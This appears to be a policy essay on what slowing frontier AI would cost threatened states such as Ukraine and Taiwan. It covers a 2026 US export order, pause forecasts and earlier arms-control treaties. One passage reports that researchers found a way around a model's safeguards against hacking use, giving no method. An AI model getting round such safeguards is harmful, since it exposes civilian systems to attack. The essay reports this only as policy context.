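Stupak also said that Ukraine was about to receive an advanced model for use at the front, with no restrictions from the developer. The claim of unrestricted use at the front is unconfirmed and was probably a misunderstanding. The developer is OpenAI, and its terms are narrower. On 23 September 2026 it offered Ukraine's government access to Daybreak, its cyber defence programme, to protect civilian infrastructure. Through the Ministry of Digital Transformation, Ukrainian teams would get tools to find weaknesses in software and to develop and test repairs more quickly. *Ukraine is already on the front line* (Stan, 2026) gives the same civilian purpose. In a note added to Stupak's answer, OBOZ.UA's editors name the model as GPT-5.6 Sol and describe it as a defence against cyberattacks.

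The offer is still valuable. Ukraine's cyber emergency team handled nearly 6,000 incidents in 2025, about 16 a day, including attacks on hospitals, energy companies and telecommunications. Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos called the country's cyber defence powerful but badly overstretched, 24tv.ua reports. Ukraine has too few specialists, and a model that drafts repairs saves them time. But when OpenAI made the offer, it had already released a newer model, GPT-6 Sol. Ukraine was glad to have a model that was no longer the latest, which suggests that it could tolerate waiting a few months for the next one.

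Faster AI development also gives attackers the same tools. 24tv.ua reports that hackers have tried to use AI to break into Ukrainian government, military and diplomatic systems. About 100 American companies have warned in an open letter that time is running out to build reliable defences against AI-assisted attacks.

When a new model can find software flaws that people missed, defenders need time to repair every affected machine. Early access gives Ukraine a head start that lasts until Russia gets a model about as good. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites Epoch AI research showing that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. Chinese companies let anyone, including Russia, download many of their models. Ukraine's head start is therefore perhaps half a year if it gets an American model on the day of release, and less if it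 gets an older one. A slowdown that kept this gap the same would not shorten the head start, and it would give Ukraine's specialists longer to recover before the next model exposed new flaws.

### The American cut-off of June 2026

In early June 2026 Anthropic extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. Less than two weeks later the American government told the company to cut off all foreigners. Winter-Levy (2026) recounts this in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a report written with Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

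The order reached Anthropic on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of the same model with extra safeguards for public use. It applied to every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* explains that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

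The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards against its use for hacking. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and that other public models could do the same. David Sacks said Anthropic had refused to fix it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (2026). Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the order "a massive wake-up call" for anyone who had hoped Washington would not use this kind of leverage. The European Commission said the order underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty.

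In late June the Commerce Department let selected American organizations use Mythos again. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June and that Anthropic began restoring access the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, and promised the government earlier access to models that could affect national security. It also blocked most uses of Amazon's method, though this meant refusing some harmless requests.

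Some foreign users waited longer than others to regain access. Fable returned gradually to the public, but Anthropic could at first release Mythos only to American organizations and still had to arrange access for its international partners with the government, according to MLex (2026). The White House had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, the model family Ukraine would be offered in September, to a few approved partners, but later dropped that restriction too.

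The order was a form of AI caution, since its stated purpose was to keep a dangerous capability out of the wrong hands. A hospital abroad that relied on Fable to check its software would have lost access within hours, even though the order did not slow the training of new models. For a country under daily cyberattack, suddenly losing a tool could be worse than a much longer wait for a model it has never used, because its specialists would already have built their work around the tool.

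### How much growth would a slowdown cost?

A threatened state needs economic growth partly to pay for its defence, so lost growth would eventually mean fewer weapons. But people can keep using today's models while companies stop training better ones. Rodriguez (2026) makes this point on the 80,000 Hours podcast, in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, and argues that businesses and scientists have barely begun to use the models they have. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* goes further and predicts that current capabilities would bring years of growth even if frontier development stopped, provided companies build enough data centres.

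Both claims are plausible, but neither is backed by a measurement. New models can also make old tasks cheaper, and a slowdown would delay those savings. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that better models would add half a percentage point to a country's growth each year. A two-year halt would then leave its economy about 1 per cent smaller. A country at peace would hardly notice, but one that spends a large part of its income on defence would have to cut something. The true figure for Ukraine may well be lower than half a point, because bombed power stations and a shortage of workers probably hold its economy back more than the quality of its software does.

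### Four possible worlds for middle powers

Whether a slowdown helps or hurts also depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and colleagues think middle powers should base their choices on how fast the frontier advances and on the "frontier premium", their term for how far the best systems outperform free or inexpensive ones. When the premium is small, a country that loses access to the best model can switch to one nearly as good.

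The two variables give four scenarios. In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. One company or a small group has systems that others cannot easily copy, so the United States has both the means and the motive to restrict them, and the world divides into countries with advanced AI and countries without it. In Transform or Die, progress is fast but the premium is small. In Tiered Access, progress is slow and the premium is large. In Adopt for Advantage, progress is slow and the premium is small.

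The table shows how a slowdown would affect a threatened state in each case. These effects are inferences from the two variables and go beyond the Carnegie report's conclusions.

| Scenario | If the adversary's AI slows too | If only America's AI slows |
|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Helps a state that might lose access, but may cost one with secure access part of its advantage | Affordable at first, because the lead is large |
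| Transform or Die | Helps most, by giving the state time to adapt its army and networks | Most dangerous, because rivals can soon overtake |
| Tiered Access | Changes little, since getting access matters more | Slowly uses up the lead of the state's allies |
| Adopt for Advantage | Changes little, since most gains come from using existing models well | Costs little at first, though rivals may overtake |

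A country's own strengths can change these results. Ukraine adapts quickly, so it might do better than Russia if AI advanced fast and both had similar models. A slowdown would then reduce that advantage. A state with a slow bureaucracy and outdated networks would have more reason to want the extra time.

In 2026 progress was fast, and the American order showed how a government could exploit a large premium. But Chinese models were only about half a year behind, so the world was somewhere between Chokepoint World and Transform or Die. A slowdown has the greatest effects in these two scenarios, and those effects depend most on whether it also binds the adversary.

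Winter-Levy and colleagues advise middle powers to find a part of the AI supply chain that others cannot do without, because this helps in almost every scenario, especially the dangerous ones. Taiwan has its chip factories, and Ukraine's nearest equivalent is its knowledge of modern war. According to 24tv.ua, Jamie MacColl of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, said that Western technology companies help Ukraine partly out of altruism and partly for the valuable data and intelligence the war gives them. This gives Ukraine some bargaining power, but much less than a monopoly would.

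Forethought, a British research group, suggests that middle powers build secure data centres for frontier companies in return for guaranteed access, use so much AI that cutting them off becomes expensive, and invest in the companies themselves. These suggestions suit rich countries at peace. A data centre in Kharkiv would be a target for Russian missiles, and Ukraine has little money to buy shares. The think tank Chatham House considers aligning with an AI superpower the most rational option for some states with acute security threats, because they get the best technology quickly without having to develop it. However, the superpower may change its priorities or impose its own rules. Aligning with one is probably still Ukraine's best choice, and a written guarantee of access during any slowdown would be one way to compensate it for the risk.

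### A six-week delay that postpones danger by two or three days

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

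The estimate comes from a computer model of how AI speeds up its own development. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain their preferred setup for the model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

1. They estimate how much faster AI makes the programmers at the leading companies. If it makes them one and a half times as fast, the extra speed is 0.5.
2. They estimate how long this extra speed takes to double, and project it forward. After one doubling, the programmers would be twice as fast as they would be without AI, and after two doublings three times as fast.
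3. They continue until a company would sooner dismiss its human programmers than give up AI for coding. This tells them how much "effective compute", a combination of computing power and better algorithms, AI needs to reach that level.
4. They then project how AI takes over the rest of AI research, after which progress becomes faster still.

The effect of a pause is how much it delays the date when AI reaches a given level. That date is very uncertain with or without a pause, so the group reports the median of many possible results.

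The estimated delay is so short because Anthropic postponed only its large training run. Its researchers can keep looking for better methods with the models they already have, then use those methods when the run begins. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research continued and would make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time. Lifland also thinks the computer model's estimate of the delay is slightly too low.

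Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because Anthropic may lose customers and part of its lead over OpenAI in six weeks, while the delay hardly changes when somebody develops dangerous AI. A Ukrainian specialist waiting for Anthropic's next model might get it up to six weeks late, but could use a competitor's in the meantime. The military loss would be close to nothing, and the delay itself would improve safety about as little, although Anthropic is also using the time to improve its security.

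Other measures would have larger effects. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop better ones. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, but they used the same computer model, so their result is not independent confirmation. Four months is far short of the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September, and a measure strong enough to gain that much time would also delay useful models by much more.

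All these figures depend on the group's view that AI is already greatly accelerating its own development. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), every forecaster expected AI to match the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed it down. The update relied on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, but METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI contributes less to research than the group thinks, pausing the large training runs could delay progress by more.

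### Does the adversary slow down too?

A slowdown binds the adversary if the adversary's AI also improves more slowly, whether because the adversary signed an agreement or because it cannot get better models elsewhere. In a one-sided slowdown, the threatened state or its allies hold back while the adversary carries on. Frost (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that Western worries will not make China and Russia slow down and that both will use AI for espionage, cyberwar and their armed forces, so Western restraint would bring only disadvantages. This is the usual objection to pacing, and many supporters of caution accept part of it. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" while they pace.

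ChinaTalk gives reasons to doubt the objection's assumption that Chinese AI would keep improving at the same speed. America's leading companies have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as China's, which should put them about 13 months ahead. Chinese companies seem to make up about half of that gap by training their models on the answers of American ones, a technique known as distillation. They also save money by waiting until training materials become cheaper and American companies have shown which methods work. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. However, the evidence on distillation is thin, and a slowdown of several years would be much riskier than one of a few months.

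Holding finished models back from release for longer could preserve America's lead better, because Chinese companies could not learn from models they couldn't use. If distillation saves China six months and American companies hold their models for an extra six months, the balance might hardly change. But customers would wait too. Ukraine would get its next cyber defence model half a year later, even though an American company had already built it. Unless America's friends had early access, the kind of caution that best protects America's lead would therefore do them some of the most direct harm.

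A slowdown that also bound China would avoid most of the strategic disadvantage. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. People could keep using today's safe applications, and the parties would check each other's compliance because trust between them is lacking. Lifland would pause American research first to show China that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, Lifland would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

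Amodei objects that a pause would let authoritarian states develop advanced AI first. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says this seems to be an objection to pausing without China, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. The distinction is important, but no agreement on such a pause exists, and in September both Washington and Beijing reacted badly to the idea of pacing, so a threatened state cannot plan its defence around one.

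For Ukraine, an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development might be enough to constrain Russia, even if Russia never signed it. Russia has no frontier developers, according to Stupak, so it depends on Chinese models and on American ones that it accesses by deception. If both countries slowed down, Russia would have to wait longer for better models. Russia and Ukraine could both still improve the small programs in their drones.

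Taiwan's position differs from Ukraine's because its adversary is one of the two countries that would have to agree to a slowdown. If only the United States slowed down, China could narrow the gap in technology that both might use in a war over the island. If both slowed down and could verify it, Taiwan would have less to fear from a sudden Chinese breakthrough. Taiwan therefore has much more reason than Ukraine to insist on China's participation before supporting a long slowdown.

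## How threatened states have treated earlier limits on weapons

Governments that feared an attack have signed limits on weapons, and some later abandoned them. They tended to accept limits when a stronger country offered something in return or when they had little use for the weapon. Several changed their minds once an enemy outside the treaty seemed more likely to attack.

### Ukraine's nuclear weapons

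When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its soil, meant for long-range missiles and bombers, and at least 2,600 smaller ones for the battlefield. This was more than Britain, France and China had combined. Ukraine's parliament had declared in 1990, four years after the Chernobyl disaster, that the country would have no nuclear weapons, and the battlefield warheads went to Russia by May 1992. Disputes with Russia over Crimea and the Black Sea Fleet then made many deputies reluctant to give up the rest. In November 1993 parliament approved a disarmament treaty but claimed it required Ukraine to give up only 42 per cent of the strategic warheads.

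In January 1994 the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed on a trade. Ukraine would send all the warheads to Russia, Russia would supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations, and the United States would help pay for dismantling the missiles. On 5 December 1994, in Budapest, Ukraine joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which all members but five promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In the Budapest Memorandum of the same day, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to:

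- respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders;
- refrain from threatening or using force against it, except in self-defence or as the UN Charter otherwise allows;
- refrain from economic coercion;
- seek immediate help from the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons;
- not use nuclear weapons against Ukraine themselves, unless it attacked them together with a nuclear-armed state;
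- consult if questions arose about these promises.

No country promised to fight for Ukraine in the 1994 Budapest Memorandum. American negotiators insisted on the English word "assurances" because "guarantees" would have suggested a duty to send troops, as in NATO. The Ukrainian and Russian texts use a word that means "guarantees".

The last warheads left Ukraine by June 1996. In February 2014 Russian soldiers without insignia seized Crimea, and Russia annexed it in March. Russia's foreign minister refused to take part in the consultations the memorandum promised, and President Vladimir Putin argued that a revolution in Kyiv had created a new state to which Russia had promised nothing. After eight years of war in eastern Ukraine, Russia invaded the rest of the country on 24 February 2022. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions and sent weapons, which was more than the memorandum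 required, but Russia's veto kept the Security Council from acting against it. Five days before the invasion, Zelensky had said in Munich that if those consultations failed again, Ukraine would have every right to doubt the whole 1994 bargain.

Ukraine had no working nuclear deterrent when it disarmed, although many Ukrainians now think disarming was a mistake. The American political scientist John Mearsheimer had warned in 1993 that Ukraine needed the weapons to deter Russia. But Ukraine had only physical custody of the missiles while Moscow held the launch codes, as the historian Mariana Budjeryn explains in *Inheriting the Bomb* (2022). Ukrainian engineers could probably have replaced the controls eventually, since Ukrainian firms had built many Soviet missiles and guidance systems. However, Ukraine had no factory for making or servicing warheads, and its existing warheads were ageing.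 The missiles were also designed to reach America and were poorly suited to nearby targets.

A Ukrainian nuclear bomb would have taken years and a lot of money while the country's economy was collapsing. The West would have treated the new state as an outcast, and Russia might have attacked before the weapons were ready. Nobody can know whether Ukraine would have escaped a later invasion if it had got through those years. It certainly could have kept some conventional strength. In 1999 it gave Russia several bombers and hundreds of cruise missiles to pay off gas debts, and in 2022 Ukrainian military intelligence said that Russia was firing some of those missiles at Ukraine.

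The Budapest agreement is therefore weak evidence that a threatened state will give up a weapon it relies on, and much stronger evidence that promises without enforcement can fail to protect a country that disarms. Even so, Ukraine has stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty through more than twelve years of Russian aggression, partly because leaving would put at risk the Western help it needs.

Two other threatened states, South Korea in the 1970s and Taiwan in 1988, ended secret nuclear weapons programmes under pressure from the United States, on which both depended for their defence. Three more, Israel, India and Pakistan, never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons.

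### Why Russia's neighbours left the mine ban

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans antipersonnel mines, which explode when someone steps on or touches them. Such a mine resembles a simple autonomous weapon, because it explodes without anyone judging whether the person who set it off is a soldier or a child. The convention still allows anti-tank mines and charges that a soldier sets off by hand. Russia, the United States and China never joined.

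On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. They said that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that they wanted their soldiers to have every means of defence. Two weeks later Finland said it intended to leave too.

| Country | Vote in parliament | Withdrawal took effect |
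|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 16 April 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 8 May 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 4 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 19 June 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 25 June 2025 (lower house) | 20 February 2026 |

President Stubb defended Finland's decision to leave the convention by pointing out that Russia was outside it and used mines ruthlessly. Finland has a small population to guard its border of about 1,340 kilometres with Russia. Russian minefields also did much to stop Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023. This only partly supports leaving, because many of the mines that stopped Ukrainian vehicles were anti-tank mines, which the convention permits.

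Ukraine could not leave in the same way. A withdrawal takes effect after six months, but a country that is then at war has to wait until the war ends. In July 2025 Ukraine told the UN that it was suspending the convention, arguing that it gave Russia an unfair advantage. Several members objected that the convention has no provision for suspension and forbids these mines "under any circumstances". The objectors have the better legal argument, because a ban that members could suspend in wartime would protect hardly anyone. But the episode also showed how little effect a legal argument can have. Human Rights Watch had reported in 2023 that Ukrainian forces appeared to have scattered antipersonnel mines around Izium in 2022, and in November 2024 the United States had decided to supply more.

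The main objection to all these decisions is that mines mostly hurt civilians, often years after a war. Civilians made up 84 per cent of the recorded casualties of mines and other leftover explosives in 2023, according to the Landmine Monitor, a yearly report by campaigners. Norway's foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, also said that if Europeans weakened their commitment, armed groups elsewhere would find it easier to use mines again. The damage to the treaty has so far been limited. In 2025 the UN General Assembly still supported it by 159 votes to 1, with Russia opposed and 19 countries abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

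Lithuania has also left the 2008 convention on cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area. It was the first country to withdraw from the treaty. Its parliament voted to leave in July 2024, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. The government argued that Russia was using these weapons in Ukraine and that a country preparing to defend itself should not rule out an effective weapon. Critics replied that many bomblets fail to explode and later kill civilians, and that Lithuania's departure would make it easier for other countries to leave. Estonia, Latvia, Finland, Poland and Ukraine had never joined, so Ukraine did not break the treaty when it accepted American cluster shells in 2023.

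### Threatened states that kept their promises

Norway is the only one of the six NATO members with a land border with Russia that stayed in the mine ban, and it also belongs to the cluster munitions treaty. It helped create both treaties, and its border with Russia is less than 200 kilometres long, so it gives up less by forgoing these weapons than Finland would. Moldova had more reason to worry, with Russian troops on its territory and a tiny army, but it did not join the withdrawals of 2025 either. It may have judged that it could not win a war even with mines.

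South Korea gave up much more when it joined the ban on chemical weapons and destroyed its stockpile by 2008, even though North Korea never joined and probably has thousands of tonnes of such weapons. India, which has two hostile nuclear-armed neighbours, finished destroying its chemical weapons in 2009, but both neighbours had joined the treaty.

South Korea's case shows that a country will sometimes accept a weapons treaty its enemy has not joined. A government can accept the imbalance if it has other ways to deter an attack, and South Korea has a strong army and an American ally. Finland and the Baltic states also have allies, through NATO, but they still wanted mines. Their planners have to hold the border until help arrives, and mines, unlike nerve gas, are useful for that.

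### Four years of votes on autonomous weapons

The UN General Assembly has considered a resolution on autonomous weapons each year since 2023. Few armies depended on these weapons when the voting began, so governments could support limits before they had much to give up. The table shows the vote totals and how several threatened states voted.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (committee vote) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
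| For | 152 | 166 | 164 | 163 |
| Against | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Abstained | 11 | 15 | 7 | – |
| Ukraine | For | Abstained | For or absent | Not against |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | For | Abstained | For or absent | Not against |
| Poland | For | Abstained | Abstained | Not against |
| South Korea | For | For | For or absent | Not against |
| India | Against | Abstained | For or absent | Not against |
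| Israel | Abstained | Abstained | Against | Against |

The 2023 and 2024 figures come from the voting records in the UN General Assembly's two resolutions titled *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023, 2024). The United Nations' summary of the 2025 vote names only opponents and abstainers. The 2026 vote took place in October in the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

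Ukraine, Poland and the Baltic states moved from supporting the UN resolution on killer robots to abstaining in 2024. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) notes that many of the countries that abstained were investing heavily in military AI. That is a plausible reason for the abstentions, but it does not explain why Ukraine and the Baltic states returned to supporting the resolution a year later, when they were investing even more. They were not simply following the United States either, which voted for the resolution in 2024 and against it in 2025.

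The location of the talks may explain more. The 2024 resolution set up consultations in New York, open to every UN member. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) criticises the 2025 text for dropping that approach and supporting the existing talks in Geneva. Those talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which regulates particularly cruel or indiscriminate arms and takes decisions by consensus. Russia belongs to the convention, so any rule agreed there would have Russia's consent. A neighbour of Russia could reasonably prefer that to another treaty like the mine ban. This is only an inference from the votes, and Poland abstained both times.

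Israel became more openly opposed over the four years, while India became less so. Human Rights Watch lists both, with Russia and the United States, among the countries that repeatedly used the consensus rule to block treaty talks. India's delegates hinted at its reasons in November 2026, when only India and Israel opposed a resolution on regional arms control that Pakistan had put forward with Belarus. ETV Bharat's *India, Israel Vote Against UNGA Draft On Regional Conventional Arms Control* (2026) quotes the Indian objection that the security concerns of states do not "politely stop at their regional borders". A limit that covered only India and Pakistan would not restrict China.

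A government can vote against a resolution to limit a weapon without wanting that weapon. In 2025 Israel, France, Britain, Russia and the United States were among nine countries that voted against a resolution demanding human control over the systems that command nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had already promised such control, so they probably objected to other parts of the resolution, which also called for the total elimination of nuclear weapons.

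### The declaration at A Coruña

Some governments prefer promises that are not legally binding. At the summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, governments could endorse 20 principles. These affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and call for clear chains of command, risk assessment, testing and training. Under the principles, governments would also share information about their oversight "where consistent with national security", according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*.

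The *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Foreign Ministry, 2026) had 35 supporters originally and 45 by July, according to the list that accompanies it. The list includes Ukraine, South Korea, Pakistan, Finland and Norway, but not Poland, the three Baltic states, Israel, India, the United States or China. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies, notes that more than 60 countries had endorsed the document from the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024.

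Ukraine thus supported principles that several safer neighbours did not. They probably placed few new limits on it, because its own rules already require a human to verify targets. Its support could reflect restraint or convenience, and it is hard to tell which when a declaration requires so little.

### What the Geneva conference decided

The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons began meeting on 16 November 2026 to review it and decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted negotiations to finish within a year. More than 100 governments supported new law, but all 128 members had to agree. RBC-Ukraine reports that diplomats told The Guardian the Russian delegation had deliberately dragged out the talks.

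Early on 21 November the conference agreed on a weaker plan, which gives government experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement and said that a binding treaty was still possible. In CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had again decided it was enough to talk. His complaint is fair about the pace, but after more than a decade of discussion, the plan does give the experts a text to write.

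Threatened states took different positions. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) lists Israel, the United States and Russia as opponents of binding rules. South Korea wanted a non-binding agreement, as did Japan, Türkiye, Britain, France and Germany. RBC-Ukraine and LB.ua, both citing The Guardian, report that Ukraine was among the countries that supported a new protocol or would accept one.

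Ukraine's support for a protocol fits the reasoning behind its mine policy, though the two seem to conflict. A protocol adopted by consensus would need Russia's agreement, while the mine ban bound Ukraine but not Russia. Ukraine also risked little by supporting a protocol, since Russia was likely to block it. Its support would be tested if Russia accepted a rule and Ukraine had to trust that Russian drones obeyed it. Compliance would be harder to verify than with missiles, which inspectors can count, because an army could remove a human check from a drone with a software update.

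The consensus rule leaves threatened states to choose between deadlocked talks on autonomous weapons and a treaty negotiated elsewhere. Supporters of the mine ban escaped a similar deadlock in the 1990s by negotiating outside the Geneva forum, and they finished in little over a year. Willing countries could do the same for autonomous weapons and would get a stronger text, but Russia would probably stay out. Threatened states might also leave such a treaty if they expected an attack, as Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided to leave the mine ban.

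### Where the comparison with frontier AI fails

The mine ban kept Finland's army from laying mines it wanted to use. A limit on frontier AI would not take anything comparable from most threatened states, because few of them train frontier models. Within months of leaving the mine ban, Estonia, Finland and Latvia signed the call for control of frontier AI. These decisions are consistent, because the mine ban limited the three countries' own defences, while the AI controls they asked for would limit companies in other countries.

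The reason Russia's neighbours gave for leaving the landmine treaty would also apply less to an AI pacing agreement. Their restraint on mines did nothing to restrain Russia, whereas a slowdown in the United States and China would probably delay Russia's access to better models too. The withdrawals are therefore poor evidence that these states would reject pacing, but they strongly suggest that the states would leave an agreement that also restricted the software in their drones.

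Some threatened states have more at stake. South Korea would have to limit its own AI companies, and Taiwan might have to withhold chips. For them, a frontier agreement would be more like the older treaties, and South Korea's attitude toward binding rules in Geneva suggests that it would bargain hard.

For Ukraine, the closest parallel is the Budapest Memorandum. Ukraine would be accepting later or more restricted access to frontier models in exchange for promises from the countries that control them, and it has good reason to ask who would enforce those promises.

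An agreement on frontier AI would also depend more on particular members than the mine ban does. Five governments have left the mine ban, but it still has more than 160 members and protects people in most of the world. An AI agreement could likewise survive the departure of Estonia or Poland, but it would lose most of its effect if the United States or China left.

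## Who should bear the costs of caution

An agreement on frontier AI would depend mainly on the United States and China, so other governments may be tempted to leave the costs to them. If the agreement prevented a global catastrophe, it would protect Ukrainians and Congolese as much as Americans, whether or not their governments had contributed. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good, and countries tend to provide too little of it because each can benefit while leaving others to contribute.

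Suppose each of ten countries can take a safety measure that costs it $3 billion and gives every one of the ten, itself included, $1 billion of protection. If they all take it, each country pays $3 billion for $10 billion of protection. But a country that drops out saves $3 billion and loses only $1 billion of protection. If every government drops out for this reason, each country misses a net gain of $7 billion.

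Frontier AI fits the example only partly, because few countries have companies that could slow it down, so free riding by Estonia, for example, would do little harm. Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council in September 2026 that the threat was one "that none can contain alone", according to The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Even the United States could not contain it alone, since one developer elsewhere that carried on might be enough to cause a catastrophe. It is harder to say what would persuade the two leaders to slow down, and what anyone owes to the countries a slowdown would hurt.

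### Three principles and five countries

People who argue about the costs of climate change usually appeal to three principles of fairness: those who cause a danger should pay, those who benefit should pay, and those who can most easily afford it should pay. Under the UN climate convention of 1992, members should act according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", which means that all have some duty but rich countries should take the lead. The convention lists Ukraine among the industrialized countries that should limit their own emissions, but not among the richer ones that should also help poorer countries pay.

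The table applies the principles to AI, with the Democratic Republic of the Congo as the low-income state.

| | Causes the risk? | Benefits from AI? | Can afford to pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | More than any other country | Most of the profits and a military lead | Yes |
| China | Yes, from about half a year behind | A great deal | Yes in total, but output per person is about a sixth of America's |
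| Taiwan | Indirectly, by making most of the advanced chips | High export earnings | Yes in money, but giving up chip sales could endanger it |
| Ukraine | Hardly at all | Help with software and cyber defence | No, because of the war |
| Congo | Hardly at all | Very little so far | No |

Under all three principles, the United States would pay the most, and Ukraine and Congo would pay little. The principles conflict on how much Taiwan and China should pay.

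Taiwan's responsibility depends on whether supplying a dangerous industry counts as causing the danger. Under the climate convention, countries report the emissions from fuel burned on their own territory, so emissions from Saudi oil count against the country that burns it. By the same rule, Taiwan would owe little for chips that American companies use. But Taiwan is rich and benefits enormously from selling those chips. It may be fairest for Taiwan to contribute money to a safety agreement, but others should not expect it to give up chip sales without something in return, since the chips also help protect it.

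"Those who benefit" can also mean the people whom caution would protect. If every life counts equally, Congo would then owe more than four times as much as Taiwan because its population is that much larger, and few would call that fair. The principle is more convincing when it applies to profits from AI.

China counts as a developing country under the climate convention, and it could argue that American AI companies are ahead and should slow down first. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that bound rich countries but not developing ones, and the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which had those terms. An AI agreement that excused China would probably fail in Washington for the same reason, and it would also be much less safe. The United States and China, as the two leading developers, would therefore have to accept the same limits, and any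 allowance for China's lower income would have to be financial.

In general, responsibility for causing the risk is the best guide to who should slow down, because only those creating the risk can stop creating it. Ability to pay is a better guide to who should compensate the others, but income alone is a poor measure of that ability. The climate convention requires its members to consider countries that depend heavily on selling fossil fuels, and an AI agreement could make a similar allowance for countries that face attack.

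### What governments have asked for

Pakistan, which is threatened by a larger, nuclear-armed rival next door, has given the clearest statement of what poorer countries fear from an AI slowdown. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council on 23 September that Pakistan took calls to pace frontier AI seriously, but that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". According to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026), Dar warned that a safety agenda could become a strategy of technological exclusion if a few set the pace and restrictions held everyone else back. He also wanted humans to limit the speed and nature of AI's future capabilities.

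Dar therefore objected to a few countries or companies controlling access, not to slower progress itself. His warning applies well to export bans, which leave the leaders free to advance, but less well to a limit on the largest training runs, which would mostly bind the leaders and give Pakistan time to catch up. Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which China initiated. That fits awkwardly with Dar's objection to a handful of governments deciding for everyone, although a founding member can hope for some influence.

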